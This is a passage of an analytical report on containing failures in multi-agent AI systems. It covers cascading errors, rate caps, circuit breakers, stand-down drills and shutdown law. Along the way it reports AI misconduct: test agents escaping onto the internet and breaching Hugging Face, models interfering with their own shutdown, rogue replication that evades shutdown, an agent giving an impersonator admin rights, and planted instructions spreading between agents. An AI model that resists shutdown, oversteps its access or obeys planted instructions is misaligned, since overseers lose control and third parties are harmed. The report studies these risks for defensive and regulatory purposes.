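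Agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and even different models often do. A study of more than 350 language models, which Reid and colleagues cite, found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A company that has three agents vote on whether an invoice is genuine therefore gets much less than three independent opinions. Agents also tend to shift towards an apparent majority, even a mistaken one, because developers train models to be agreeable.

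Errors also pass from one agent to the next. In mid-2025, agents from several developers were organising an event in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share a chat and a file system. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts. Another, asked to look it up, created an empty file with the list's name. Every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Using a mix of models did not stop the error from spreading.

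A group of agents can also do damage when none of them has made a mistake. If several agents share a daily allowance of calls to an outside service, each has reason to use it freely, and it runs out for all of them. In simulations of fisheries and pastures, groups of language models with neutral instructions usually exhausted the resource quickly, even though a sustainable strategy was available.

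The table lists the failures most relevant to engineering controls, with the main controls that Reid and colleagues suggest for each.

| Failure | What happens | Suggested controls |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading errors | One agent accepts another's wrong output and builds on it | Fixed message formats; checks at each handover; return to the last good state |
| False consensus | Agents settle on the same wrong answer | Different models; votes cast before agents see one another's answers |
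| Cascading infection | A planted instruction passes from agent to agent | Monitored channels; filtering and rewording of messages; fewer permissions |
| Shared-resource failure | Agents together use up something they all need | Quotas or prices; slowdowns and pauses when total use gets too high |
| Destabilising dynamics | Many agents react to one signal at the same moment | Compulsory delays before transactions; group monitoring with circuit breakers |
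| Orphaned sub-agents | Sub-agents keep running after their parent stops | Shutdown signals that reach sub-agents; limited lifespans; caps on sub-agents, calls and resources |
| Rogue replication | An agent copies itself, obtains computing power and evades shutdown | Caps on resources, numbers and total spending; less capable models |

Much of the evidence for these failures comes from simulations. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted rarely connected agents on purpose in mid-2026, except in coding tools that start several workers at once. The OpenAI agents that coordinated through a shared board in July are the clearest real case involving hundreds of agents.

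### A simple model of spread

Suppose that each failing agent causes, on average, R further agents to fail. One failure then leads to R more, those lead to R² more, and so on. When R is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

The total is 2 at R = 0.5, 5 at R = 0.8 and 10 at R = 0.9. At R = 1 or above, the expected total is infinite in an unlimited population. A real company has a limited number of agents, so the spread ends when there are no more agents to affect or when someone intervenes. The model is an illustration, and the values of R used here are not measurements.

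An operator can break R down by the routes along which a failure travels. For example, suppose a failing agent does three things:

- It messages 10 other agents, each with a 3% chance of failing as a result, which adds 0.3 to R.
- It starts two sub-agents, each with a 20% chance of inheriting the fault, which adds 0.4.
- It writes to a file that 10 more agents read, each with a 1% chance of failing, which adds 0.1.

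R is then 0.8, and one failure leads to an average total of five, including the first. If the operator caps messages at five recipients, allows only one sub-agent and lets only five agents read the file, R falls to 0.4 and the expected total to about 1.7. Halving the contacts therefore cuts the further failures by more than four-fifths, from 4 to about 0.7.

The total number of failures in a single case can differ widely from the average. If the number of further failures that each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events, about 45% of first failures cause no others at R = 0.8. But the standard deviation of the total is 10, twice the mean. An operator could therefore see many failures die out before one spreads to dozens of agents.

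The model also covers only failures that pass between agents. If 200 agents running the same AI model misread the same notice, the spread starts from 200 failures instead of one, and no limit on contact would have prevented those 200. In the payment-network case no agent malfunctions, so limiting R does not help, and the operator has to limit the total directly.

### Caps on actions, money, computing and numbers

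Reid and colleagues suggest hard limits on how fast each agent can act, how often it can call tools and how much it can consume in total. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also treats budgets for money, time, energy and tokens (the units of text a model processes) as part of an agent's design.

A rate limit restricts how much damage can happen before anyone reacts. Suppose N agents can each take r actions a minute, each action can lose at most v dollars, and the operator needs D minutes to notice and stop them. The most they can lose is

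N × r × v × D.

A hundred agents that each make 12 payments a minute of up to $500 could lose $18 million in 30 minutes, which is the monitoring delay that Carlucci and colleagues found in the public record. Capping each agent at one payment a minute would reduce the possible loss to $1.5 million. Capping the whole group at $200,000 in any hour would limit it to $200,000, even if the company added another hundred agents.

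Caps on computing power limit how long an agent can keep trying and how many copies of itself it can run. They are useful when the harm involves no sum of money that could be capped, as in an attack on another company's servers. But they are crude, because a single call that uses little computing power can delete a database.

A limit on the number of agents has to apply to their owners. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents. A limit on each agent does little when its owner can get around it by registering more. Enforcing a limit on owners depends on verified identities.

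### Restricted channels between agents

An operator can let only listed pairs of agents communicate, and only through a channel it monitors. It can also replace free text in their messages with fixed fields. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a chatbot asks a booking agent for a flight without naming the departure airport, and the booking agent assumes the trip starts from head office. If the airport were a required field, the booking agent would stop and ask for it. But fixed fields can't prevent every misunderstanding. An order with a quantity of 18 may mean 18 bags to the buyer's agent and 18 crates to the supplier's.

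A rule on channels should cover everything that one agent can write and another can read, including messages, shared files, calendars, code and stored memory. In AI Village, an empty file helped to spread the error, and OpenAI's package service became a message board although nobody had built it as one. Reid and colleagues also suggest recording who created each shared item and on what evidence. Such a record would have distinguished the agent's own empty file from a real contact list.

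These restrictions make agents less useful as a team. An agent that is allowed to contact only two others cannot ask a third for a missing fact, so someone has to predict which agents will need to communicate.

### Circuit breakers and their thresholds

A circuit breaker halts activity automatically when a measured quantity passes a set limit. To catch failures that involve a group of agents, it has to measure the group's total. The limit is hard to choose, because a low one stops ordinary work and a high one lets a fault run longer.

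Suppose a company's agents make an average of 1,000 payments an hour, day and night, and the hourly count is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 100. A fault then adds 100 extra payments in the first hour, 200 in the second, 300 in the third, and so on. The table shows how three thresholds would perform if ordinary payments stayed at their average during the fault.

| Threshold per hour | False halts in normal operation | Hour in which the fault causes a halt | Extra payments by then |
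|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | About one every two days | Second | 300 |
| 1,300 | About one a month | Third | 600 |
| 1,400 | About one every three and a half years | Fourth | 1,000 |

If each payment is $5,000, raising the threshold from the lowest to the highest removes almost all the false halts but lets an extra $3.5 million go out. The right threshold depends on whether the company can recover the money and on how much a halt costs. Real payments are less regular than this. Month-end payments might exceed all three thresholds even when nothing is wrong, so the company would need a separate limit for those days.

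A slower fault might escape all three. Fifty extra payments an hour is only half a standard deviation, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Over a day, the excess is 1,200 payments on top of an expected 24,000. If the hours vary independently, that is about 2.4 standard deviations and much easier to notice. Operators should run several breakers that measure activity over different periods, as well as one that reacts within seconds to a sudden surge.

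The response can also come in stages, as Reid and colleagues suggest. The company could slow its agents at 1,200 payments an hour, pause new payments at 1,300 and stop the whole group at 1,400. A false alarm at the first stage would cause only a short delay. Even so, the report describes setting thresholds as "non-trivial".

Reid and colleagues would also hide the trigger conditions from participants on a shared platform, so that their agents do not learn to stay just short of them. This complicates regulation, because any threshold written into law is public. A regulator could instead limit the loss allowed before a halt, and let each operator show an auditor the confidential threshold that keeps losses within that limit.

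### Staged release

Reid and colleagues recommend testing a group in a sandbox with few agents and few possible actions, then adding more as confidence grows. They also suggest introducing faults, such as a corrupted message or an unavailable sub-agent, to see whether the group keeps them from spreading. An operator could estimate R in such tests by planting a harmless, marked error in one agent at a time and counting how many others repeat it after receiving it directly from that agent.

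A failure that stays contained in a small trial can still spread in a larger group. Suppose a failing agent messages every other agent once, and each message has a 2% chance of causing another failure. With 21 agents, R, the average number of new failures each failure causes, is 20 × 0.02, or 0.4. With 51 agents, R reaches 1, even though the agents themselves have not changed. The operator has to measure R again at each stage of expansion, or fix the number of contacts per agent so that R does not grow with the group.

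These tests are expensive because the same starting point can produce different results, so the operator has to repeat each one many times. Reid and colleagues also warn that simplified simulations differ widely from real deployments. The operator should therefore set low caps on money and actions in the first stages of live operation, and raise them only after seeing how the group behaves.

### Trading rules and the Knight Capital loss

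Automated trading is the closest precedent for these controls. Programs place orders far faster than people can review them, and many programs react to the same prices. Algorithmic trading contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, in which US shares temporarily lost about $1 trillion in value.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in the same year. It applies to broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves) that have access to the markets. Their controls must address erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed pre-set thresholds for the firm's total credit and capital, according to a legal alert on Mondaq. Seward & Kissel's *SEC Fines Knight Capital 12 Million* says the rule is meant to protect other traders and the financial system as well as the firm itself.

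The rule was already in force when Knight Capital, a US broker-dealer, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. The SEC (2013) traced the loss to Knight's order router, the program that sent customers' orders to the market. In 2005 Knight had moved a section of the router's code. The move broke a function that Knight did not intend to use but had left in place. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code to take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme. According to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, staff failed to copy the code to one server and nobody checked. When the market opened, orders for the new programme triggered the broken function. The router could no longer detect when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more.

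Knight's router sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes, about 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders. By the time it stopped, Knight was net long about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and net short about $3.15 billion in 74, according to the SEC order quoted by Courthouse News.

Knight had several chances to prevent or limit this. Before the market opened, an internal system began emailing staff about an error in the router. It sent 97 emails, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Knight had also set capital thresholds, but had not linked its risk-monitoring tool to order entry, so exceeding a threshold did not stop orders. It also had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Even a generous limit of 1,000 outgoing orders per customer order would have stopped the router at 212,000 orders or fewer, a number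 it passed in less than two and a half minutes at its average rate.

Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of its loss, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC charged it separately for each missing control, including the comparison of orders and adequate testing of new code. It also criticised Knight's own reviews, which had mostly listed existing controls and checked that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* advises other firms to have controls that halt a system in response to "its own aberrant behavior".

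The EU's later rules are more specific. Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, requires investment firms that use trading algorithms to limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages they send to trading venues. Firms must also limit how many times an algorithm can repeat a strategy. The system disables an algorithm that reaches this limit until a designated member of staff turns it back on, which is close to the control that Knight lacked. Firms must release new algorithms within preset limits, and their real-time monitoring must produce alerts within five seconds of an event. The regulation leaves each firm to set most of the trading limits itself.

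### What carries over to agents

Much of this design would suit agents. An operator could place limits at the last point before an action leaves the company, apply them to the total across all agents, and require a named person to restart a group after a halt. The Knight case also suggests a test for auditors. They should push the measured total past its threshold in a trial and confirm that the agents stop, because a threshold that triggers nothing can look the same in the documentation as one that works.

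Trades are easier to add up than most agent actions. Every order has a price and a quantity, so a firm can combine its orders into one figure for its exposure. No such figure combines a deleted table, an email to a customer and a change in access rights. An operator can keep a separate total, with its own limit, for each kind of action that is hard to undo, such as deleting records or sending messages outside the company. But a fault that spreads across several kinds of action may stay below every limit.

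Financial trades pass through known venues. A firm-level rule cannot stop many compliant firms from selling at once, but an exchange sees all its orders and can pause trading. Agents, by contrast, act through email, cloud services, websites and payment systems, and nobody sees all of their activity. Reid and colleagues found that no single operator can halt a failure that spreads across shared infrastructure such as model registries and identity providers. No standards body has brought the operators together to build a joint way to halt such failures, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered a wide halt.

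Regulators could start with services that already resemble exchanges. The payment network in the invoice case receives every firm's retries, so it could cap them at 4,000 a minute and schedule the rest for later. Each of the ten thousand agents would then retry about once every two and a half minutes. Some invoices would be late, but the network would have a much better chance of staying up.

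## Shutting agents down and reaching a safe state

Stopping all ten thousand invoice agents at once would still have left the payments they had already sent in the network's queue. A circuit breaker can halt agents automatically, but people have to deal with the work those agents leave in other systems. Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that the term "kill switch" hides this difficulty because it names a device, when stopping is a practice that depends on law and institutions.

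Perez had two language models from rival developers classify about 1,400 reported incidents to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. Nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis. Where a stop should have been possible, most cases involving agents or physical harm lacked the technical means to stop the system, while most cases of informational or economic harm lacked anyone with clear authority to do so. The proportions are rough because language models did the classifying.

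### Stopping an agent with a payment pending

Suppose the invoice company now lets its agent release payments. At 14:00 the agent releases a $48,000 payment to a supplier whose bank details a fraudster changed that morning. The company's bank accepts the instruction and holds it for the 15:00 batch. At 14:10 a routine check against the supplier register raises an alert.

| Step | What the company does | What can go wrong |
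|---|---|---|
| Detect | The alert reaches the payments manager at 14:10 | The alert waits in a queue |
| Decide | She orders a stop at 14:14 on her own authority | She has to find a director first |
| Halt the processes | Staff stop the harness, all sub-agents and the scheduler | The scheduler starts the agent again |
| Revoke credentials | Staff cancel the agents' tokens and block renewal | A forgotten sub-agent keeps a valid token |
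| Cut network links | Staff close the agents' routes to the bank and to email | Staff lose their own route to the bank |
| Deal with instructions already sent | Staff list the day's payments and cancel the pending ones | The payment software treats a cancellation as a failure and sends the payment again |
| Reach a safe state | No agent can move money, and staff make urgent payments by hand | Payroll is due and only the agent can release it |
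| Confirm | Staff check the bank's own records after the 15:00 batch and again the next morning | Staff check only that the agent has stopped responding |

Halting the agent has no effect on the $48,000. Perez lists six places where someone can halt an agentic system: the model, its interfaces to tools, the server that runs the harness, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. Halting the system at any of these places does not cancel an instruction that another company has already accepted. Cutting the power may also destroy the logs that staff need to find such instructions.

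Staff should first block new calls at the enforcement point, which takes effect immediately and leaves the records intact. If they begin by revoking every credential, they may revoke the only one the bank accepts for cancelling payments. The company therefore needs a separate cancellation credential that a person holds and no agent can use.

A stop saves the money only if

D + A + H + C < W.

Here D is the time to detect the problem, A the time to decide, H the time to halt the agent and C the time to cancel the payment. W is how long the bank can still cancel the payment after its release. If detection takes 10 minutes, the decision four, halting two and cancelling 20, the total is 36 minutes, well within the hour.

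If detecting and deciding each took the 30 minutes that OpenAI's August procedure allows, the total would be 82 minutes, and the money would be gone. For an instant payment, W is a few seconds, so only a check before release can help.

### What makes a state safe

Perez explains that IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines one category of stop that cuts power immediately and another that brings the machine to a controlled stop first. A chemical plant usually needs a controlled sequence, because an abrupt halt can release heat and pressure that the running process contains.

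Whether an agent can be stopped safely at once depends on what it is doing. Staff can stop an agent that summarises the news at any moment. An agent stopped while moving customer records between two databases may leave half of them in each, so the harness should finish or reverse the current batch before stopping the agent. If the agent is attacking someone, though, an immediate halt is better, even if it damages the database.

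The operator has to define the safe state for each task in advance. For the payment agent, it could consist of four conditions:

- No agent can start a payment.
- A named person has cancelled or approved every pending payment.
- The logs and the agent's stored memory are intact.
- People can make urgent payments by another route.

An auditor can check each of these. The harness and other software outside the model must bring them about, because some models have interfered with their own shutdown in experiments, as Perez notes.

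The safe state also has to last until someone has a good reason to restart. In July, OpenAI's agents were back on the internet a day after the company restarted its evaluations. A restart rule could require a named person to record what caused the stop and which test shows that the repair works.

### Who may order a stop, and who answers for inaction

A law that requires stopping an agent must specify who may order the stop and when, what state is safe, and who is accountable if nobody acts in time. Perez surveyed forty laws, guidelines and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. None of the forty fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when to restart.

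California's refinery rules are one model for deciding who can shut an agent down. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, the state required refinery employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown and let the qualified operator in charge order one. An AI company could go further and make stopping the default, so that a serious alert would end a run unless a named person recorded a reason to continue. Under that rule, someone at OpenAI would have had to put their name to the advice in June to let an ExploitGym run continue.

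The system also has to verify who is giving a shutdown order. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator rights to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. Attackers can therefore use an unauthenticated stop command against a company.

People with the authority to shut an agent down may not use it. Airline rules require pilots to abandon an unstable landing approach, but they do so in only about 3% of cases, according to Flight Safety Foundation research that Perez cites. This is a reason to hold a specific person or company responsible for ignoring an alarm, as well as for not having a shutdown switch.

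Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, Article 14(4)(e) will require that a human overseer can interrupt such a system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The provider must build this capability, and the deployer assigns the overseer. Under Article 26(5), the deployer must also suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

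These provisions only partly answer the four questions. The deployer largely judges for itself whether the trigger has occurred, the Act does not define a safe state, and no public authority can use the stop button. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, takes over the provider's duties even if another company still runs the model. These duties can therefore pass to a company less able to carry them out. The invoice company's agent would probably not count as high-risk.

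The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agentic AI on 20 August 2026, which formal guidance will eventually replace, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* lists the ability to halt agents rapidly among the subjects the advice covers. The NCSC also advises organisations to identify possible failure scenarios, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. Identifying these scenarios is a sensible first step in defining a safe state, because the right state for a payment agent, for example, depends on what might be pending when it fails.

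Earlier NCSC guidance, summarised by CyberMaterial, asks organisations to establish before deployment who owns an agent, who monitors it and who has authority to shut it down. The guidance is clearer than Article 14 on who may order a shutdown, but it isn't binding.

Two voluntary documents from standards bodies deal with the engineering. IEEE 7009 covers fail-safe design for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers the controllability of automated AI systems, including how people observe a system's state and take control from it. The idea of a handover applies well to agents, because when an agent is stopped, people take over its unfinished work and need to know, for example, which payments it has already sent.

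Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, allocates responsibility more completely than any other national instrument Perez found. After a serious incident, developers and providers must act to fix, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies can also require a suspension. The American proposal to give the government a similar power is more detailed but covers far fewer companies.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

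Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026. The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies to any company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It exempts personal, academic and non-commercial uses.

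The Department of Homeland Security would require these companies to maintain the ability to stop the model from producing output, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the companies would carry out any order themselves, and officials would have no direct access to their servers.

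The department could issue an emergency order once it had determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down;
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

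The bill's harm thresholds are far below those in California's SB 53. The other three kinds require no injury or damage, so the bill could also cover near misses.

| Action | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Department issues binding rules on shutdown capability | 90 days after enactment |
| Department publishes voluntary standards for shutdown | 180 days after enactment |
| Company reports a covered incident | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
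| Company preserves the model and its records, notifies users and confirms that it has carried out an order | As soon as practicable |
| Company asks the department to reconsider an order | 48 hours after the order, which stays in force |
| Department decides on that request | Five days; no answer counts as a refusal |
| Company asks a federal appeals court to review the order | 60 days after the order |

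Violations could cost a company up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day if they breach the emergency provisions. However, a technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose shutdown mechanism failed in an emergency might use this clause to escape a penalty.

The bill requires a company to be able to stop its system and to obey an order, but not to stop the system on its own initiative when an alarm goes off. It requires no drills or other routine tests of the shutdown capability, and the audits it does require come after an order. It does not deal with payments or messages already sent. It also would not cover a bank that only uses someone else's model for its own payments.

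### Whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face breach

A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The breach began during a security test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports.

The scope of the exclusion is unclear. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the department could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents reached the internet. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing" or require it to happen in a controlled environment, so OpenAI could reply that ExploitGym was still structured testing after the agents reached the internet.

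The company test creates a second difficulty if it applies to each system separately. OpenAI was not offering the internal research model to anyone. It was offering GPT-5.6 Sol, but had released it only in 2026, so that model had earned nothing in the previous calendar year. On this literal reading, the bill doesn't cover any new model until at least the January after its release, and those early months may be when the owner knows least about the model's behaviour. A court might instead count a company's whole family of models together, and the department could fix the problem when it updates the definitions.

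Even with full coverage, an emergency order would have come too late. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it ended, so its report would have been due on 4 August. OpenAI could already stop the runs, but it failed to detect the attack in time or act on earlier warnings, and the bill does little about either problem.

Two changes would make the bill cover a similar breach. The testing exclusion could end as soon as a test affects any outside system, and the duties could apply to unreleased models at companies that already meet the revenue threshold.

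On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. It had gained ten more cosponsors by 5 October, nine of them Democrats, according to PolicyRisk. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before it lapses in January. He joins the House Democratic leadership that month, which should improve the prospects of a new version.

### Kennedy's bill and the objections to shutdown rules

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, has proposed a simpler rule. His AI Emergency Button Act would require every advanced AI model sold in the United States to have a kill switch, which the company would control. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in mid-September the Senate had no timetable for a vote. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, but Senator Rand Paul, also a Republican, blocked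 the request by objecting. This bill too will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, its training and any derivatives they controlled, but the governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

Paul was concerned about the bill's breadth and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into "drug prescription analysis", according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first, but Kennedy rejected this as a delay.

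The worry is fair for a rule that covers every advanced model, regardless of what the model does. H.R. 9917 avoids most of it by covering only very large developers, though its cost thresholds are a poor measure of the harm a system could do. A better rule would base its requirements on what the agent has the power to do. A program that checks prescriptions for errors needs little more than an off button and a pharmacist who can work without the program. If an agent orders and dispenses drugs, it needs the full sequence, including a way to recall orders already placed.

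In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, says it is "very unlikely" that officials could use a shutdown law to solve a cyber intrusion immediately. He is probably right about federal orders, which require a determination and consultation with two other agencies. An operator can stop an agent much faster, as AISI did in July, but even AISI acted too late to prevent the first unsanctioned actions.

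The draft of the House bill that Lieu posted is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. These dates do not support the concern, also reported by Reason, that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident.

Stopping a model can harm people who depend on it. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, as Perez recounts. Fable 5 did not return worldwide until 1 July. This is a strong argument for narrower switches, such as ones that suspend a single account or disable a single capability.

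H.R. 9917 includes account-level suspension and directs the department to consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure. Customers also need their own plans. A hospital that relies on one model should know how to operate for a day without that model, since an ordinary outage could have the same effect as a suspension.

Shutdown is hardest to ensure for copied open weights. Once a developer publishes the files that make up a model, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy that the developer cannot switch off. Under H.R. 9917, the department would consider how developers release weights, but no rule can remove the copies already on thousands of private machines. A shutdown duty on whoever operates an agent would still help, because the operator can shut off the harness, credentials and network links whichever model the agent uses. It would not stop a criminal who runs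 everything himself, so in that case potential victims' own defences matter more than a shutdown rule.

Thierer also warns that companies might meet the legal minimum and do no more, producing "a sort of false baseline of safety". A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu instead expects developers who can shut down their agents to win customers from those who can't. Neither offers evidence. The risk Thierer describes is greatest if the law requires only that a switch exist, so regulators should also require results showing that the switch works.

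### Stand-down drills

In a stand-down drill, an operator stops its working agents without warning its staff and measures how long each step takes. At the invoice company, an auditor could plant four harmless items: a $1 payment to the company's own second account, a sub-agent whose parent has finished, a job scheduled for that night, and an email waiting to go out. The auditor could then trigger an alert and start timing.

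The auditor records when a person saw the alert, when someone ordered the stop, when the last tool call succeeded, and when staff found each planted item. For the rest of the afternoon, staff make urgent payments by hand. The next morning, the auditor checks that none of the four items has gone through. In a separate trial, someone without authority uses the manager's display name to request a stop, and the request should fail.

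Drills may also make people more ready to act. In February 2026, a man was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston for more than 20 minutes while riders walked past, until an employee stopped it. He later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the emergency buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, it was stopped within about two minutes, according to Perez. One case is weak evidence, but it fits the experience with pilots, who had both the means and the duty to act.

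A few successful drills are weak evidence of reliability. A stop procedure that fails 22% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing twelve monthly drills in a row. Operators could therefore automate the technical part of the drill, such as halting a test agent and checking that its token no longer works, and run it every day. A year of daily successes would make a failure rate above 1% unlikely, if the runs were independent and the system stayed the same. Full drills with staff could be less frequent because they interrupt real work.

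The pass mark for a drill can come from the operator's own systems. If a company's bank makes payments final an hour after release, and the company needs 82 minutes to cancel one, it fails the drill. It would then have to speed up its response or arrange for the bank to hold agents' payments for longer.

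## What binding law requires

The EU AI Act and the American state laws in force mainly require companies to assess and manage risk, and let them choose the controls. None of these laws requires an operator to run a stand-down drill, and they name few of the other controls described so far. Because the choice is left to companies, the laws can still apply as technology changes, but auditors often have nothing definite to test.

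### Three kinds of rule

A law can prescribe a mechanism, a result or a process. To address wrong payments by an invoice agent, for example, a legislature could prescribe a mechanism by requiring the company to hold every payment above $5,000 until a person approves it. It could instead set a result by limiting losses from wrong payments to $50,000 a year. Or it could prescribe a process by requiring the company to work out how its agent might pay the wrong account and to reduce the risk.

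Compliance with a rule that prescribes a mechanism is easy to check, but the regulator has to know that the mechanism works and notice when it becomes obsolete. The European Commission proposed such a rule for shopping agents on 11 November 2026, in its draft Digital Fairness Act. Under Article 26, according to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), consumers would choose at first use whether to confirm every purchase, only those that meet criteria such as a maximum price, or none. If the agent's supplier is paid for proposing a purchase, the agent would have to disclose this and obtain confirmation, whatever the consumer had chosen. The draft is not yet law, and Article 26 excludes financial services. The EU's trading rules already contain a binding example, the repeat limit that disables an algorithm until staff turn it back on.

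The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, specifies the outcomes that organisations must achieve. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the Dutch tax authority argued that it had not discriminated against benefit applicants because a poorly understood scoring model, rather than a person, had marked them as suspected fraudsters. The data protection regulator rejected this argument. A regulator that specifies outcomes does not need to consider how a system works, but it has to measure the outcomes and decide how much failure to tolerate.

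The probability of a rare failure is hard to measure. If n independent runs pass without a catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe per run is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing that the chance is below one in a million therefore takes about three million clean runs, under conditions that match real use. Reed and colleagues add that rules that require a result tend to soften in practice. Regulators publish guidance, companies that follow it avoid heavy penalties, and the duty weakens to something like due diligence.

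A duty to manage risk takes the least technical knowledge to write, because the company supplies the detail. Enforcing it takes much more, because the regulator has to judge whether the company's assessment was competent. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, warn that detailed process rules turn into box-ticking. They also describe a perverse incentive for companies to monitor their systems less, since close monitoring produces evidence against them and minimal monitoring lets them plead ignorance. A legislature could weaken that incentive by setting a minimum level of monitoring, which would add a prescribed mechanism to the process rule.

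### When an agent is high-risk in the EU

The AI Act has no legal category for agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) argues that an agent nonetheless meets every part of the Act's definition of an AI system, and that its provider's duties depend on where the agent works, what it does and whose rights it affects. An agent that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness is high-risk. An agent that checks invoices and triggers payments is not, and an agent that writes and deploys code generally isn't either. Articles 9 and 15 apply only to high-risk systems, so they cover an agent that only ranks CVs but not the invoice agent with access to $8 million.

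Agents in critical infrastructure such as water and electricity supply are high-risk if they serve as safety components. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, narrowed the definition of "safety component". According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), software meant solely for automation, efficiency or convenience has no safety function. But the amended definition, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), still includes a component whose failure endangers people or property. A waterworks that uses an agent to schedule its pumps and save electricity therefore could not rely on the agent's stated purpose alone to treat it as exempt.

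The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives their original general start date as 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses such as recruitment, credit and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Legislators blamed the delay on late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are nevertheless fixed, so the duties will start even if the standards are late again.

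Systems put on the market before the relevant date come under these duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The supplier of a recruitment agent launched in November 2027 could therefore avoid the high-risk rules for years by making no significant changes to the agent's design. But suppliers often replace the model inside an agent, and they will probably disagree with regulators about whether a new model is a significant change.

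### What Articles 9 and 15 demand

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to follow a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system before release against metrics and probability thresholds it defined in advance. The Act does not set these thresholds, so one provider could accept ten times the error rate of another, and both could comply if each had a defensible reason.

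Article 15 comes closer to requiring an outcome. In the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, high-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults in the system or its environment, particularly those arising from interaction with people or other systems. Providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. The only technique named for this purpose is redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". Because of the word "may", an auditor could not treat the lack of a backup alone as a breach.

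According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the cybersecurity rule in the same article requires a system to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance. This rule would cover an instruction planted in an applicant's CV, but not an agent that gets around a refused request on its own initiative, because no third party is involved. In the agent's case, a regulator would have to rely on Article 9 or on the general duty of resilience.

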